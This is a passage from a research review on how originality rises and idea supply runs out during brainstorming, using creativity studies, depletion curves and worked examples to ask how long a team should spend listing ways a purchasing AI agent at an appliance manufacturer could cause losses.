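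Other evidence on shifting doesn't settle the matter. Barbot and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hubert and colleagues, who found that people's shifting ability influences the shape of the rise. In the German data, people whose ideas covered fewer categories had the steeper rise, as Beaty and Silvia's result would suggest, but they also had fewer ideas, and that alone may explain it. Shifting may not be a single ability. Feng, Kalaivanan and colleagues (2026), in *Set-shifting and task-switching make differential contributions to divergent thinking in adolescence*, distinguish two forms that contribute differently to adolescents' divergent thinking.

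Wang and colleagues' evidence on inhibition comes only from brain recordings, with usable data from 24 students. Students with weak inhibition showed more upper alpha, a type of brain rhythm, over the left front of the brain early in the task than late. Wang and colleagues interpret this as effort to suppress obvious ideas, which is possible, but these students' ideas improved about as much as everyone else's. Hughes et al. (2026) describe the findings on inhibition and flexibility in creative thinking as inconsistent, and suggest that differences in how researchers measure them may explain this.

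A stronger test would interfere with people's control and see how their ideas change. Kleinkorres, Forthmann and Holling (2021), in *An Experimental Approach to Investigate the Involvement of Cognitive Load*, gave 51 people a second job in half of the tasks. A digit appeared after each answer, and participants had to press a key whenever they saw a third odd digit in a row. This should have made their ideas worse if creative ideas depend on control, but it hardly changed anything. When participants were trying to be creative, their scores were 2.93 both with and without the digits. Kleinkorres and colleagues think the digits were too easy to cope with, since a new one appeared only after the participant had answered. There was weak evidence that the extra load lowered quality near the end of the session, when control might matter most. So the one experiment that tried to manipulate control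 directly gives the executive account little support, though it was not a hard test of that account.

### Replacing minutes with an instruction

If people's ideas become more original largely because they change strategy, a facilitator could ask for a better strategy from the start. Telling a group to set aside obvious ideas might then save some of the time it would otherwise spend working through them.

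Barbot and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Kaya and Acar in which people told to be original produced more original and more elaborate ideas early in the list. Their later ideas were still more original than their early ones. Early ideas tended to come from people's experience more than late ones did, much as Gilhooly and colleagues had found. The results varied greatly with the object and the instructions, and order explained from 0.03% to 14.7% of the variance.

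Kleinkorres and colleagues made the comparison more directly, because the same 51 people worked under both instructions. In two of their ten-minute tasks, participants had to name as many uses as possible, and in the other two, uses that were as unusual as possible. Four objects appeared in turn on the screen. Three judges rated every idea from 1 to 5. The fitted ratings below are calculated from the study's published coefficients, and the other columns are averages over the tasks with and without the digits.

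| Instruction | Ideas in ten minutes | Fitted rating at the start | Highest fitted rating in ten minutes | Share of ideas from a category not yet used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many uses as possible | 49.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 31% |
| Uses as unusual as possible | 29.5 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 47% |

After eight or nine minutes, the typical idea from people told to aim for quantity was still rated below the typical first idea from people told to aim for the unusual. In this experiment, the instruction made a bigger difference to the ratings than ten minutes of generating ideas did.

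The instruction did not remove the rise, though. Ratings went up by about 0.5 points when people aimed for the unusual and by about 0.65 when they aimed for quantity. Kleinkorres and colleagues consider the evidence for a difference between the two slopes weak, and one of their two measures of model fit favoured a model with no difference. They suspect that people who try to be unusual from the beginning have less room to improve. Students in the studies by Beaty and Silvia and by Wang and colleagues also improved with time, although both groups had instructions to be creative or original. The benefits of an instruction and of extra time therefore seem to add up.

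Under both instructions in the experiment, ratings rose during the session while the share of ideas from unused categories fell. This doesn't fit the explanation that people improve by moving on to new categories. Some of the fall is unavoidable because the first idea always opens a new category and the number of categories is limited. But the late improvement must have come at least partly from better ideas within categories people had already used.

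People also wrote 20 fewer ideas in ten minutes when they were told to aim for the unusual. Some of the missing ideas probably never occurred to them. They may have thought of others and left them out as too ordinary, which would raise the average rating without improving anybody's thinking. Leaving out "build a wall" does no harm in a creativity study, but an employee at the appliance manufacturer who leaves out forged invoices because they seem too ordinary may keep the most serious route off the list.

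A facilitator can avoid this by asking for the obvious routes first and writing them on the whiteboard before telling the group to set them aside. Gilhooly and colleagues' strategies can also be turned into more specific instructions than "be original". The employees will probably begin with memory, such as a fraud somebody saw at a previous firm. To use disassembly, they would split the agent's job into reading stock levels, comparing offers, placing orders and paying invoices, and ask what could go wrong at each step over a day and over a year. Asking about a year of comparing offers could lead them to the five suppliers that all depend on one factory.

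Nobody in these studies tried this on threats, and it may work less well than expected. Gilhooly and colleagues observed that people who took objects apart had more novel ideas, but telling others to do so may not help them as much. Beaty and Silvia cite earlier work in which people with higher fluid intelligence made better use of complex strategies, so some employees may gain more from the instruction than others.

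## How quickly do ideas run out?

In most laboratory tasks, people produce new ideas more slowly over time, even when they are trying to be creative, as in Beaty and Silvia's brick task. The value of another ten minutes depends on whether this slowdown, called depletion, outweighs the small gain in originality of later ideas.

### A curve from naming animals

The usual description of depletion comes from research on memory. In 1944, Bousfield and Sedgewick studied how people list the members of a familiar category, such as fruits or animals. They described the length of the list after $t$ minutes as

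$$N(t) = N_\infty\,(1 - e^{-\lambda t}).$$

Here $N_\infty$ is the ceiling, the number of items the person would list with unlimited time, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly they approach it. The formula follows from one assumption, that a person's pace at any moment is proportional to the number of items they have left:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \lambda\,(N_\infty - N).$$

A person with a ceiling of 20 and a $\lambda$ of 0.3 per minute starts at 6 items a minute, slows to 3 a minute after listing ten, and slows to 0.3 a minute when only one is left. The common explanation is that people keep searching the same part of memory, so more and more of what they find is already on the list.

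Wixted and Rohrer (1994), in *Analyzing the Dynamics of Free Recall*, reviewed the timed memory studies and found that most reported either this curve or a hyperbola, which levels off more gradually. They point out that a final count doesn't show how fast someone approached the ceiling. Researchers need the time of every answer to measure that.

In *Use or Consequences*, Hass and Beaty (2018) recorded those times for ideas. They gave 67 online participants three minutes for each of six prompts. Three prompts asked for uses of an object, and three asked what would happen if something impossible came true. Hass and Beaty fitted the curve to each person's answers separately. The last column of the table gives $1/\lambda$, the time a person takes to produce 63% of their ceiling.

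| Prompt | Average number of ideas | Median fitted ceiling | Median $1/\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a brick | 10.1 | 10.8 | 51 seconds |
| Uses for a hammer | 9.5 | 10.8 | 64 seconds |
| Uses for a car tyre | 9.4 | 11.2 | 66 seconds |
| People are 12 inches tall | 8.4 | 12.0 | 103 seconds |
| Gravity stops | 7.9 | 10.0 | 78 seconds |
| People need no sleep | 8.8 | 10.1 | 88 seconds |

The ceiling for the brick, estimated from three minutes of responses, is probably too low. It implies that a typical person has used up 97% of their ideas by then and will never think of an eleventh use. Beaty and Silvia's students averaged 13.6 uses in ten minutes, although the two groups differed in more than the time they had. The fitted ceilings also varied widely between people, with the middle half running from about 8 to 17 for the brick.

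Short sessions can also underestimate how many ideas slower people have. *Structural differences in the semantic networks of younger and older adults* compares several sets of animal-naming data. People given one minute named about 18 to 21 animals on average, while people in another study, given ten minutes, named about 90. In the one-minute data, the older group named fewer animals than the younger one. With ten minutes, the two age groups did equally well, apparently because the older people were slower but had just as many animals to name.

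### Some questions take longer to exhaust

The question "What would happen if people no longer needed sleep?" is closer to the one in a threat-discovery session than "What can you do with a brick?" is. People took slightly longer to give their first consequence than their first use, and for two of the three consequence prompts their pace fell less sharply than it did for the brick. Hass and Beaty had predicted this because people usually have to work out a consequence rather than remember it. They also describe an experiment by Xu in which some people could list only uses that were new to them. Compared with people listing uses they already knew, this group kept a steadier pace, had a higher predicted total and gave more original ideas.

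The same reasoning may explain the fairly steady pace in the 1957 study by Christensen and colleagues, although that study counted ideas in two-minute blocks, which could hide a fast start. If invented ideas run out more slowly than remembered ones, a threat-discovery session should slow down in stages. The frauds and outages that people have seen before would come quickly and then stop, while threats that people have to reason out would keep coming at a lower but steadier rate. None of these studies tested this prediction on threats.

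The time it takes to record ideas also affects the measured pace. Barbot gives an example of two people who each turn an abstract shape into a drawing. One takes 23 seconds, including 14 seconds of thinking, and the other takes 48 seconds, including only 10 seconds of thinking. Timing only the finished drawings would make the second person seem slower to come up with ideas. In a meeting where one person writes on a whiteboard for eight people, the group may have ideas faster than that person can record them. The list then grows only as fast as that person writes, and a steady pace may only mean that the group is working through a backlog of ideas.

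### A worked example

Invented numbers show how depletion and rising originality combine. Suppose a person could think of at most 20 uses for an object, with $\lambda = 0.3$ per minute. The share of new ideas that count as original is 5% at the start and rises by two percentage points a minute. The yield of original ideas, meaning the number of original ideas per minute, is the pace multiplied by that share:

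$$y(t) = 6e^{-0.3t}\,(0.05 + 0.02t).$$

| Minute | New ideas per minute | Share original | Yield per minute | All ideas still to come | Original ideas still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 5% | 0.30 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 7% | 0.31 | 74% | 87% |
| 5 | 1.3 | 15% | 0.20 | 22% | 41% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 25% | 0.07 | 5% | 14% |
| 20 | 0.015 | 45% | 0.007 | 0.2% | 1% |

The yield of original ideas per minute peaks after about 50 seconds and then falls, although the share of ideas that are original keeps rising. The yield grows only while that share rises faster, in percentage terms, than the pace of ideas falls, and the pace falls at a constant rate of 30% a minute. At the start, the share is 5% and rises by two percentage points a minute, which is a 40% increase, so the yield grows. By minute 5, the share is 15% and the same two points are an increase of only 13%, so the yield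 falls.

More generally, if the share is $a + bt$, the yield peaks at

$$t^* = \frac{1}{\lambda} - \frac{a}{b},$$

which here is $3.33 - 2.5 = 0.83$ minutes. The result is very sensitive to $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.05$ the peak would come after 17.5 minutes. With Hass and Beaty's figure for the brick, where $1/\lambda$ is 0.85 minutes, the formula gives a negative time, which means that the yield falls from the first second. If the pace never fell, the yield would rise for as long as originality did.

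Original ideas still come later, on average, than ideas in general. In this example the person would eventually have 20 ideas, 2.3 of them original. Stopping after five minutes would lose 4.5 ideas, including about one original idea. Stopping after ten would lose one idea, including on average a third of an original idea.

### What the example implies for stopping

The share of original ideas rises as a session goes on, so there is reason to take late ideas seriously. Whether they are worth waiting for depends on how many ideas people are still producing.

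Stopping at the peak is too early, because somebody who quit after 50 seconds would leave with four or five ideas, probably none of them original. It makes more sense to continue until the ideas still to come are no longer worth the time. At minute 10, the rate is 0.07 original ideas a minute, so the next one would take about 13 minutes if the rate held. For eight employees in a meeting, that adds up to almost two hours of paid work. This is worth paying for if the idea could be the route in which five suppliers depend on one factory. But the rate would keep falling, and the expected number of original ideas after minute 10 is only about 0.3, so most groups would not get another one.

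The participants could also switch to a different question. In the example, the yield is down to 0.20 at minute 5, while a fresh question of the same kind would start at 0.30. If people need two minutes to settle into a new question and have no ideas during that time, the best time to switch is shortly after minute 5. Hass and Beaty's participants answered six prompts in a row, and each prompt brought another eight to ten ideas on average. The appliance manufacturer's employees could likewise move from the agent's payments to its choice of suppliers. Switching only works if the new question brings up different routes. "How could the agent lose us money?" and "How could the agent be used for fraud?" would bring up many of the same ones.

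A lull is weak evidence that ideas have run out. Between minutes 5 and 6, the example predicts an average of 1.2 new ideas. If ideas arrive independently, there is a 31% chance that none arrives in that minute, even though about 40% of the original ideas are still to come. A group that ends the session at the first silent minute will often stop too soon.

### Experiments that gave people more time

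Researchers have also tested the effect of time directly, by giving some people longer than others. *Is more time better for divergent thinking?* (Paek, Abdulla Alabbasi and colleagues, 2021) combined 237 effects from 22 such studies. People with more time scored an average of 0.67 standard deviations higher (Hedges' *g*, which is *d* corrected for small samples). If scores follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen person with more time would outscore a randomly chosen person with less in about 68% of pairs.

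The advantage of having more time was 0.90 in studies that compared different amounts of time and 0.49 in studies that compared a time limit with none. Paek and colleagues also found that performance rose more slowly as the difference in time grew, as it would if people were running out of ideas. Their measure is performance on divergent thinking tests, which can rise because people have more ideas, better ideas or both.

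In *Testing Conditions and Creative Performance*, Said-Metwaly, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2019) combined 57 effects from 12 studies published between 1971 and 2015. They found an overall advantage of 0.81 for longer time limits, and also analyzed the measures separately.

| Measure | Advantage of more time (*g*) | 95% confidence interval | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.89 | 0.32 to 1.47 | .01 |
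| Fluency | 1.02 | −0.58 to 2.63 | .16 |
| Flexibility | 0.74 | −1.04 to 2.52 | .22 |

Said-Metwaly and colleagues conclude that more time raises originality, but they find no convincing evidence that it raises fluency or flexibility. The estimated effect on fluency is larger than the one on originality, but it isn't statistically significant because fewer studies measured fluency and their results varied more. The findings therefore don't prove that extra time improves ideas without adding any. One study of German ninth-graders found fluency gains of 1.8 to 3.7 standard deviations, while a 2015 study by Hass found that fluency mostly fell.

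Part of the gain in originality probably reflects a larger number of ideas. Nineteen of the 22 effects behind it came from uniqueness scoring, in which totals tend to rise with the number of ideas. None came from studies that divided the originality score by the number of ideas.

In most of the 12 studies, the longer condition had no time limit, so participants could leave whenever they liked. Compared with a short limit, having no limit barely increased fluency (0.10), while a longer fixed limit increased it a great deal (2.25). Said-Metwaly and colleagues suggest that some time pressure may keep people focused. The larger figure comes from only two studies, but the difference may mean that people don't keep going just because they are allowed to.

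Said-Metwaly and colleagues rated seven of the 12 studies as weak in quality, five as moderate and none as strong. There were also signs of publication bias for fluency and for the overall result, although these may be due to the German study, which had unusually large effects.

### How short the "long" sessions were

Said-Metwaly and colleagues sorted each study's conditions into "short" and "long" instead of analyzing minutes, so their results can't be used to estimate what an extra ten minutes would add. A long session in this research can be very brief. In *Are Speedy Brains Needed when Divergent Thinking is Speeded—or Unspeeded?*, 109 people had two minutes for some tasks and eight minutes for others, and the researchers treated the eight-minute tasks as having no time pressure. People's ideas were much less creative in the two-minute tasks, by 1.64 standard deviations. That is a good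 reason not to run a two-minute session, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether to end a meeting after 40 minutes or 90.

When people are asked to name animals, they name fewer new ones per minute as the time limit gets longer, according to *Evidence for optimal semantic search throughout adulthood*. The paper says one minute is perhaps the most common limit, though other researchers have used between thirty seconds and five minutes. This memory research doesn't establish how quickly ideas run out.

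Engineering design is closer to practical work, because people have to develop a concept instead of jotting down a phrase. But even there, Liikkanen, Björklund and colleagues (2009) wrote in *Time Constraints in Design Idea Generation* that many claims about time, including the belief that time pressure hampers creative work, have little scientific basis. In a later design study included in the meta-analysis by Said-Metwaly and colleagues, Tsenn and colleagues (2014) had 39 undergraduates generate design concepts under a shorter or longer time limit. With more time, the students produced far more concepts (a gain of 1.07 standard deviations) and more varied ones (0.62). Novelty hardly changed (0.00 and 0.08 in two comparisons).

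If the novelty scores describe the typical concept, the students with more time also produced a larger number of novel concepts, since they had more concepts at the same level of novelty. But with 39 people, the study could have missed a moderate increase or decrease in novelty.

### Forty-five minutes in a dance studio

Kirsh, Stevens and Piepers (2020), in *Time Course of Creativity in Dance*, followed professionals for longer than any of the laboratory tasks above. Seven members of the Australian Dance Theatre worked alone on material for a new piece, in sessions of 15, 30 and 45 minutes. The company's artistic director set the tasks, one of which was to express decay and the loss of structure in movement. After each session, the dancers watched their own videos and marked when they had introduced, changed or dropped an idea.

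The dancers introduced 4.14 new ideas on average in the first 15 minutes, 1.29 in the second and 1.14 in the third. These averages are more informative than the totals of 83, 18 and 8, because every session had a first 15 minutes but only the longest had a third. The dancers kept 53 of the 83 ideas from the first interval (64%), 16 of the 18 from the second (89%) and 6 of the 8 from the third (75%). They kept a larger share of the later ideas, but the number kept per dancer fell from 2.62 to 1.14 and then 0.86.

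The worked example shows the same combination, but with a different measure. A dancer who keeps an idea hasn't necessarily judged it more original. Late in a session there is less time to find a replacement, which may make people less critical. It is less likely that dancers ran out of time to reject ideas, since those who dropped an idea typically did so about a minute after introducing it. There were also only 26 late ideas, so a few different decisions would change the percentages noticeably.

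The dancers' ideas ran out much more slowly than uses for a brick. If the fall from 4.14 to 1.29 followed Bousfield and Sedgewick's curve, $1/\lambda$ would be about 13 minutes, compared with one or two minutes in Hass and Beaty's tasks. A dance idea takes time to try out, and so does a route to harm, because somebody has to work through the steps. If the worked example ran at the dancers' speed, and originality rose proportionally more slowly, 41% of the original ideas would come after minute 19 and 14% after minute 39. An hour-long meeting would include most of them, but a meeting that spent half its hour on introductions and a presentation would miss more of them.

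This curve may overstate how completely people run out of ideas. It predicts only about 0.4 new ideas in the dancers' third interval, but they had 1.14. The difference could be chance, since there were only seven dancers and they differed a great deal. It could also mean that after a fast start people settle into a slow but fairly constant pace, as they would if they ran out of remembered ideas but could keep inventing new ones.

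The dancers thought that 15 minutes was enough to find ideas but too little to develop them. Several said that working alone limited them, and one said, "I could go for much longer with a partner or more people". If that holds for other work, a group may take longer than one person to run out of ideas.

### The second hour

None of these studies follows anyone past 45 minutes, and the one that gets that far has seven participants, all of them dancers. Conclusions about a two-hour or all-day session rest on extending a curve, and the choice of curve makes a large difference. With a ceiling of 20 ideas and a starting pace of 6 a minute, the exponential curve leaves practically nothing after half an hour. A hyperbola with the same ceiling and starting pace,

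$$N(t) = N_\infty\,\frac{t}{t + k}, \qquad k = 3.33 \text{ minutes},$$

leaves two ideas after half an hour and one after a full hour. In a record of a few minutes, the two kinds of curve are hard to tell apart, because a hyperbola with a higher ceiling can follow almost the same path as an exponential curve.

At the appliance manufacturer, somebody could note the time next to each route on the whiteboard. If twelve routes came in the first half hour, three in the second and three more in the third, an exponential curve would fit poorly, since the drop from twelve to three predicts fewer than one in the third. The employees would then have a reason to continue based on their own session, which studies of uses for a brick could not give them.

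## Do people stop too early?

People in the middle of a creative task usually underestimate how many more ideas they will have and expect those ideas to be worse than the early ones, although on average they are as good or better. They are therefore likely to stop early, but researchers have mostly measured people's forecasts, and rarely whether continuing would have been worthwhile.

### Another ten minutes of Thanksgiving dinner

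*People Underestimate the Value of Persistence for Creative Performance* (Lucas and Nordgren, 2015) reports seven studies, nearly all with the same structure. People worked on a task for a set time, predicted how many more answers they would produce in the same amount of time again, and then continued for that long. In the first study, 24 students at Northwestern University spent ten minutes listing original things to eat or drink at a Thanksgiving dinner. They earned a ticket in a $50 lottery for each idea that outside judges rated above average.

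The students wrote 21.8 ideas on average and expected to write 9.8 more in another ten minutes, but they wrote 15.0 more. The later ideas were also slightly more original. Forty-one raters, who saw all the ideas in random order, gave the later ones an average of 1.88 on a three-point scale, compared with 1.76 for the early ones.

Other tasks gave similar results. The table shows the average number of answers per person.

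| Task | Length of each period | First period | Forecast for the second | Actual second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanksgiving food and drink | 10 minutes | 21.8 | 9.8 | 15.0 |
| Uses for a cardboard box | 4 minutes | 12.8 | 4.9 | 7.9 |
| Slogans for a burger and fries | 4 minutes | 7.8 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| Finding a word that links three others | 4 minutes | 9.8 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| Arithmetic story problems | 4 minutes | 4.5 | 5.4 | 5.1 |

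People correctly predicted that they would slow down, but they overestimated by how much. For the cardboard box, they expected their output to fall by 62%, but it fell by 38%. Their predictions were much more accurate for arithmetic, perhaps because people solving sums can see how fast they are working. Someone looking for an unusual idea often can't tell whether they are close to one.

The tasks differ in other ways, so Lucas and Nordgren also changed a single word in one task. They asked 199 people for foods and drinks that use peanut butter in either a "creative" or a "common" way, with two minutes per period. People looking for creative ideas expected to produce 2.5 more and produced 4.3, while people looking for common ones expected 2.8 and produced 3.5. Forecasts did not seem to act as targets that people worked harder to beat. In a repeat of the cardboard box task, people who made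 no forecast produced about as many uses in the second period (8.65) as people who did (8.70).

The second periods also suggest that ideas last longer than the three-minute records imply. If the number of uses for the box followed Bousfield and Sedgewick's curve, $1/\lambda$ would be about eight minutes, compared with about one minute for objects in Hass and Beaty's study. The comparison is rough, because Lucas and Nordgren's participants paused briefly to make their forecast and could win money for their answers.

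### Felt difficulty and experience

Lucas and Nordgren think people underestimate their later output because creative work feels hard. To test this, they asked people how difficult the first four minutes had been. Some people had to find a word that links three others, such as "table" for "manners", "round" and "tennis". Among them, those who found the task harder underestimated their later output more, with a correlation of 0.25. The correlation was 0.04 among people doing arithmetic, but the study was too small to establish that the two correlations really differ. Because they only measured how hard the task felt and did not vary it, something else about the people who struggled could explain the result.

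In a further analysis, felt difficulty correlated −0.54 with the number of answers people expected to produce and −0.24 with the number they went on to produce. The feeling therefore weakly predicts output, but people give it too much weight. Nordgren goes further in *Think You’re Out of Creative Ideas?* (2016), a Kellogg Insight article from the business school where he teaches, and says that the feeling of having run out "shouldn't be listened to".

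Experienced performers also underestimated how many more ideas they would produce. Lucas and Nordgren recruited 45 performers from a large sketch comedy festival, with an average of seven years of experience, and asked them to write as many endings as possible for a comic scene. On average, they wrote 6.4 endings in four minutes, expected to write 5.3 more, and wrote 6.1. Their forecast was 12% too low, compared with 35% for the students in the Thanksgiving dinner task. Practice may have taught the comedians what to expect, but no beginners did the same task, so the smaller error could also come from the task. Comedians with more years of training or experience did not make better forecasts than the others.

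### The creative cliff illusion

The 2015 forecasts were about the number of ideas, while *The creative cliff illusion* (Lucas and Nordgren, 2020) examined the quality of ideas. Across eight studies, people expected their creativity to decline during a session, but ratings of their ideas held steady or rose.

Kellogg Insight's *Keep Brainstorming* (2021) describes several of these studies. In one, 165 people who had worked for charities predicted how creative they would be in each minute of a five-minute task, then spent the five minutes thinking of ways for a charity to raise more money. They predicted a decline, but separate raters found that the ideas became more creative. In another, 191 people judged their creativity after finishing and still thought their late ideas were less creative than their early ones. Lucas and Nordgren also found the illusion in a study that ran over several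 days.

One explanation is that people mistake how easily an idea came for how creative it is, so when ideas come more slowly, they conclude that the ideas are getting worse.

In their popular article *Your Best Ideas Are Often Your Last Ideas*, Nordgren and Lucas put the lesson more boldly than "held steady or rose". Their title is defensible even if quality never changes. Suppose every idea in the Thanksgiving study had the same chance of being a student's best. A student with 21.8 early ideas and 15.0 late ones would then have their best idea in the second ten minutes 41% of the time, because 41% of their ideas came then. Any rise in quality would increase that figure.

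In the last of the eight studies, Lucas and Nordgren examined how the illusion affects behaviour. Students and alumni of the training programme at The Second City, a comedy company, entered a cartoon caption contest with a first prize of $150. They could stop at any time within the 15-minute limit. They also answered questions about their beliefs, such as whether people tend to have their best ideas first. Three professional comedians rated the 91 submissions for novelty and funniness.

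People who believed more strongly that the best ideas come first stopped sooner and submitted fewer captions, including fewer that the judges rated highly creative. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of belief was associated with 18% fewer highly creative captions, according to a BBC article quoted in Utley's *Expect Good Ideas to Come Late*.

Utley takes this to mean that the expectation lowers people's output, and Lucas and Nordgren also write that the belief "negatively influenced" performance. The contest can't establish that the belief had this effect, because the researchers measured beliefs and did not assign them. Some contestants may know from experience that their first captions are their best, so they would agree with the statement and be right to stop early. Others may have been less keen on the task. Fewer captions tend to mean fewer excellent ones, so the 18% doesn't show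 that the average caption was worse.

Among 163 people, those who often did creative work expected their creativity to stay roughly constant, while the rest expected it to fall. This finding is also correlational, so creative work may teach people to expect this, or people who expect to keep having good ideas may be more likely to choose creative work.

In one study, Lucas and Nordgren told people about the illusion, and this weakened it. But in *How Beliefs Influence Creativity*, a talk on the same research, Lucas (2023) says that people's pessimism can be hard to correct because it comes partly from how creative work feels. An employee may know that the next idea will probably be as good as the last one and still want to stop. Researchers could run a stronger test by telling a random half of the contestants about the illusion and checking whether they work longer and write better captions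 than the others.

### What makes people stop

When a session has no time limit, people need some signal that they are finished. Nijstad and Stroebe (2006), in *How the group affects the mind*, proposed a model called search for ideas in associative memory, in which much of that signal comes from failed searches.

The model divides each search into two stages. Suppose a finance employee at the appliance manufacturer is looking for ways the purchasing agent could lose the firm money, and she thinks about invoices. In the first stage, knowledge activation, she recalls what she knows about them, such as due dates, bank details and reminders. In the second, idea production, she combines or changes what she recalled to form an idea, for example that the agent might mistake a reminder for a new invoice and pay twice. Then she searches again, perhaps starting from suppliers.

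Many searches fail. She may come back to an idea already on the whiteboard, think of one that wouldn't cost the firm anything, or think of nothing. As failures add up, people enjoy the work less, become less satisfied with it and eventually stop.

So someone who stops after several failed searches in a row has learned that the next idea will take a while, but not how good it would be.

In a threat-discovery session, whether a search has failed also depends partly on the person's judgment. Someone who thinks of the five suppliers may decide that "purchasing would notice" and never mention the idea. The idea is then lost, and the person counts the search as another failure and a reason to stop.

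### Why groups keep going

Nijstad, van Vianen and colleagues (2004), in *Persistence in brainstorming*, compared two stop rules in groups of three students with no time limit. They told half to continue until they ran out of ideas and the other half until they were satisfied with their performance. Some groups talked together. The others were nominal groups, in which three people worked separately and the researchers pooled their ideas afterwards.

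Groups that talk usually have fewer ideas than nominal groups in the same time. One reason is that members have to take turns, and in Nijstad and Stroebe's model waiting interferes with both stages of the search. In this experiment, the talking groups kept going longer under both rules and made up for their usual loss. But they spent more working time per idea, because all three members worked longer to reach the same total.

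The likely reason they kept going is that people in a group notice fewer of their own failures. *Why do we still believe in group brainstorming?* (Jarrett, 2006) describes a study in which Nijstad and two colleagues asked hundreds of students for ways to bring more tourists to Utrecht. Students who worked in groups were more satisfied with their performance than those who worked alone, and felt they had less often failed to come up with an idea. While one person is talking, the others don't have to face having nothing to say. When the researchers gave group members different projects to think about in a second study, their satisfaction and sense of failure resembled those of people working alone.

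So a lively meeting is poor evidence that its members are still having many ideas, and an employee working alone may feel finished while there are plenty left to find. An organiser who relies on how people feel will tend to let meetings run too long and solitary work end too early.

Whether men or women persisted longer also depended on the wording of the stop rule. Women continued longer than men when the rule was to stop once they were satisfied, but men continued longer when it was to stop once they ran out of ideas. Nijstad and colleagues suggest that men and women may evaluate themselves differently. Someone with a low opinion of their own performance would take longer to feel satisfied with it, but would conclude sooner that they had no more ideas.

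Stopping when satisfied is a particularly doubtful rule for finding threats. Nordgren's 2016 article advises judging the solutions found so far and continuing if they are inadequate. That makes sense for a slogan, where one good idea is enough and the team can see whether it has one. But a team looking for threats can be satisfied with every threat it has listed when it has not yet thought of the worst one.

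People can also misjudge their own new ideas. In *The Aha! Glow*, writers and physicists rated their ideas when they had them and again six months later. For ideas that had come with a sudden feeling of insight, the writers' average rating fell from 5.07 to 4.59, while the physicists' rose from 3.98 to 4.45. A group that stops because of one exciting idea may therefore be overrating it, although the physicists initially underrated theirs.

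### Difficulty as a sign of progress

If people stop because a session feels hard, it matters whether harder sessions produce worse ideas. Jia, Li and Li (2025) found the opposite in *The Role of Creative Mindsets in the Relationship Between Metacognitive Experience*, a pair of experiments on how hard a creative task feels. They gave 138 students five minutes per object to think of novel uses for a brick, a cardboard box and an umbrella. Half were asked for seven uses per object, about what students in a pilot study managed in that time, and the other half for at least 14. The second group found the task harder, but their ideas were more original on average (2.65 against 2.50, *d* = 0.47). The groups did not differ reliably in motivation.

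Jia and colleagues attribute the gain to the feeling of difficulty, which they think makes people reason more carefully. A simpler explanation is that people asked for seven uses can stop at the seventh, while people asked for 14 keep searching, and later ideas tend to be more original. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. Both support setting a target that people are unlikely to reach, so the difference may not matter much to an organiser. The higher target also didn't lower average originality, although Gonthier and Besançon found that people with more ideas tend to have less original ones.

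In their second experiment, with 214 students, Jia and colleagues used a short exercise to encourage some to believe that creativity grows with effort and others to believe that it is fixed. When the task felt hard, students with the growth belief persisted more and had more original ideas. Unlike the caption contest, this experiment assigned the beliefs, but they were about ability rather than whether the best ideas come first.

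People also seem unable to predict how original they will be. In *Metacognitive Prediction of Creative Performance in Divergent Thinking* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026), students in Beijing had 30 seconds to rank ten objects by how well they expected to do at naming unusual uses for each, then two minutes per object to name the uses aloud. The researchers compared the predicted and actual rankings of 32 students using a correlation based on how many pairs of objects each student ordered correctly.

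| What the students' rankings predicted | Average correlation | Approximate share of pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.19 | 59% |
| Flexibility | 0.14 | 57% |
| Originality | −0.12 | 44% |

The forecasts of fluency and flexibility were slightly better than chance. For originality, the students did no better than guessing, and the negative figure could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09). Sun and colleagues suspect that students picked objects for which ideas came easily, and those ideas were the common ones.

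They also acknowledge that their originality scores may be noisy, because the scores depended on how rare an answer was among only 32 people, too few to estimate rarity reliably. Noisy scores would hide a real ability to predict originality. The students predicted which object they would do well with, not which part of a session, so the study supports the creative cliff illusion only indirectly.

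### Whether the extra time is worth it

A person can underestimate how many ideas they have left and still be right to stop. Someone who expects one more idea from another hour, but would have had two, may have a better use for that hour.

Lucas and Nordgren came closest to testing this in the last study of their 2015 paper, because participants had to pay to continue. The researchers paid 91 people two cents for every idea that could help a cancer charity raise money. After four minutes, participants could pay a fee to continue for another four, or switch to an unrelated task that earned nothing. They were told that earlier participants had produced five more ideas on average by continuing, worth ten cents. 70% paid when the fee was one cent, and 38% paid when it was six cents. People who had found the first four minutes harder were less likely to pay.

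Those who switched earned 17 cents on average, and those who paid to continue earned 37. Because people chose which group to be in, a better comparison is with another 49 people who had to continue and earned 30 cents. Subtracting the higher fee leaves 24 cents, which is still more than 17, so most of the people who switched probably gave up money, if only a few cents.

This result shows that people turn down a profitable chance to continue when the alternative earns nothing. Employees who leave a meeting, however, return to valuable work, or could test routes already on the list. The study also paid the same amount for every idea, whereas in a threat-discovery session most extra routes would be worth little and a few could be worth a great deal.

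The trade-off can be written down. Let $n$ be the number of new routes that extra time would bring, $q$ the share of them that are serious and would otherwise go unnoticed, $V$ the value of finding such a route, and $C$ the value of what people would do instead. Continuing is worthwhile if

$$n\,q\,V > C.$$

If people expect only $m$ routes, where $m$ is less than $n$, their mistake changes the decision only when $m\,q\,V < C < n\,q\,V$.

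Suppose the eight employees at the appliance manufacturer could stay another half hour, at a cost of 200 euros in staff time. They expect to find two more routes but would find three, about the same proportional error as in the Thanksgiving study. A serious route is worth 20,000 euros to the firm, so staying pays if more than one new route in 300 is serious. Because the employees expect only two routes, they will think it pays only if they believe more than one in 200 is serious. If they judge that share correctly, their underestimate makes them stop too early only when the share is between one in 300 and one in 200.

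The creative cliff illusion widens the range. If the employees also think late routes are half as likely to be serious as they are, they will stop too early whenever the true share of serious routes is between one in 300 and one in 100. But nobody knows whether that share is one in 20 or one in 2,000, and this uncertainty is far larger than the errors Lucas and Nordgren measured.

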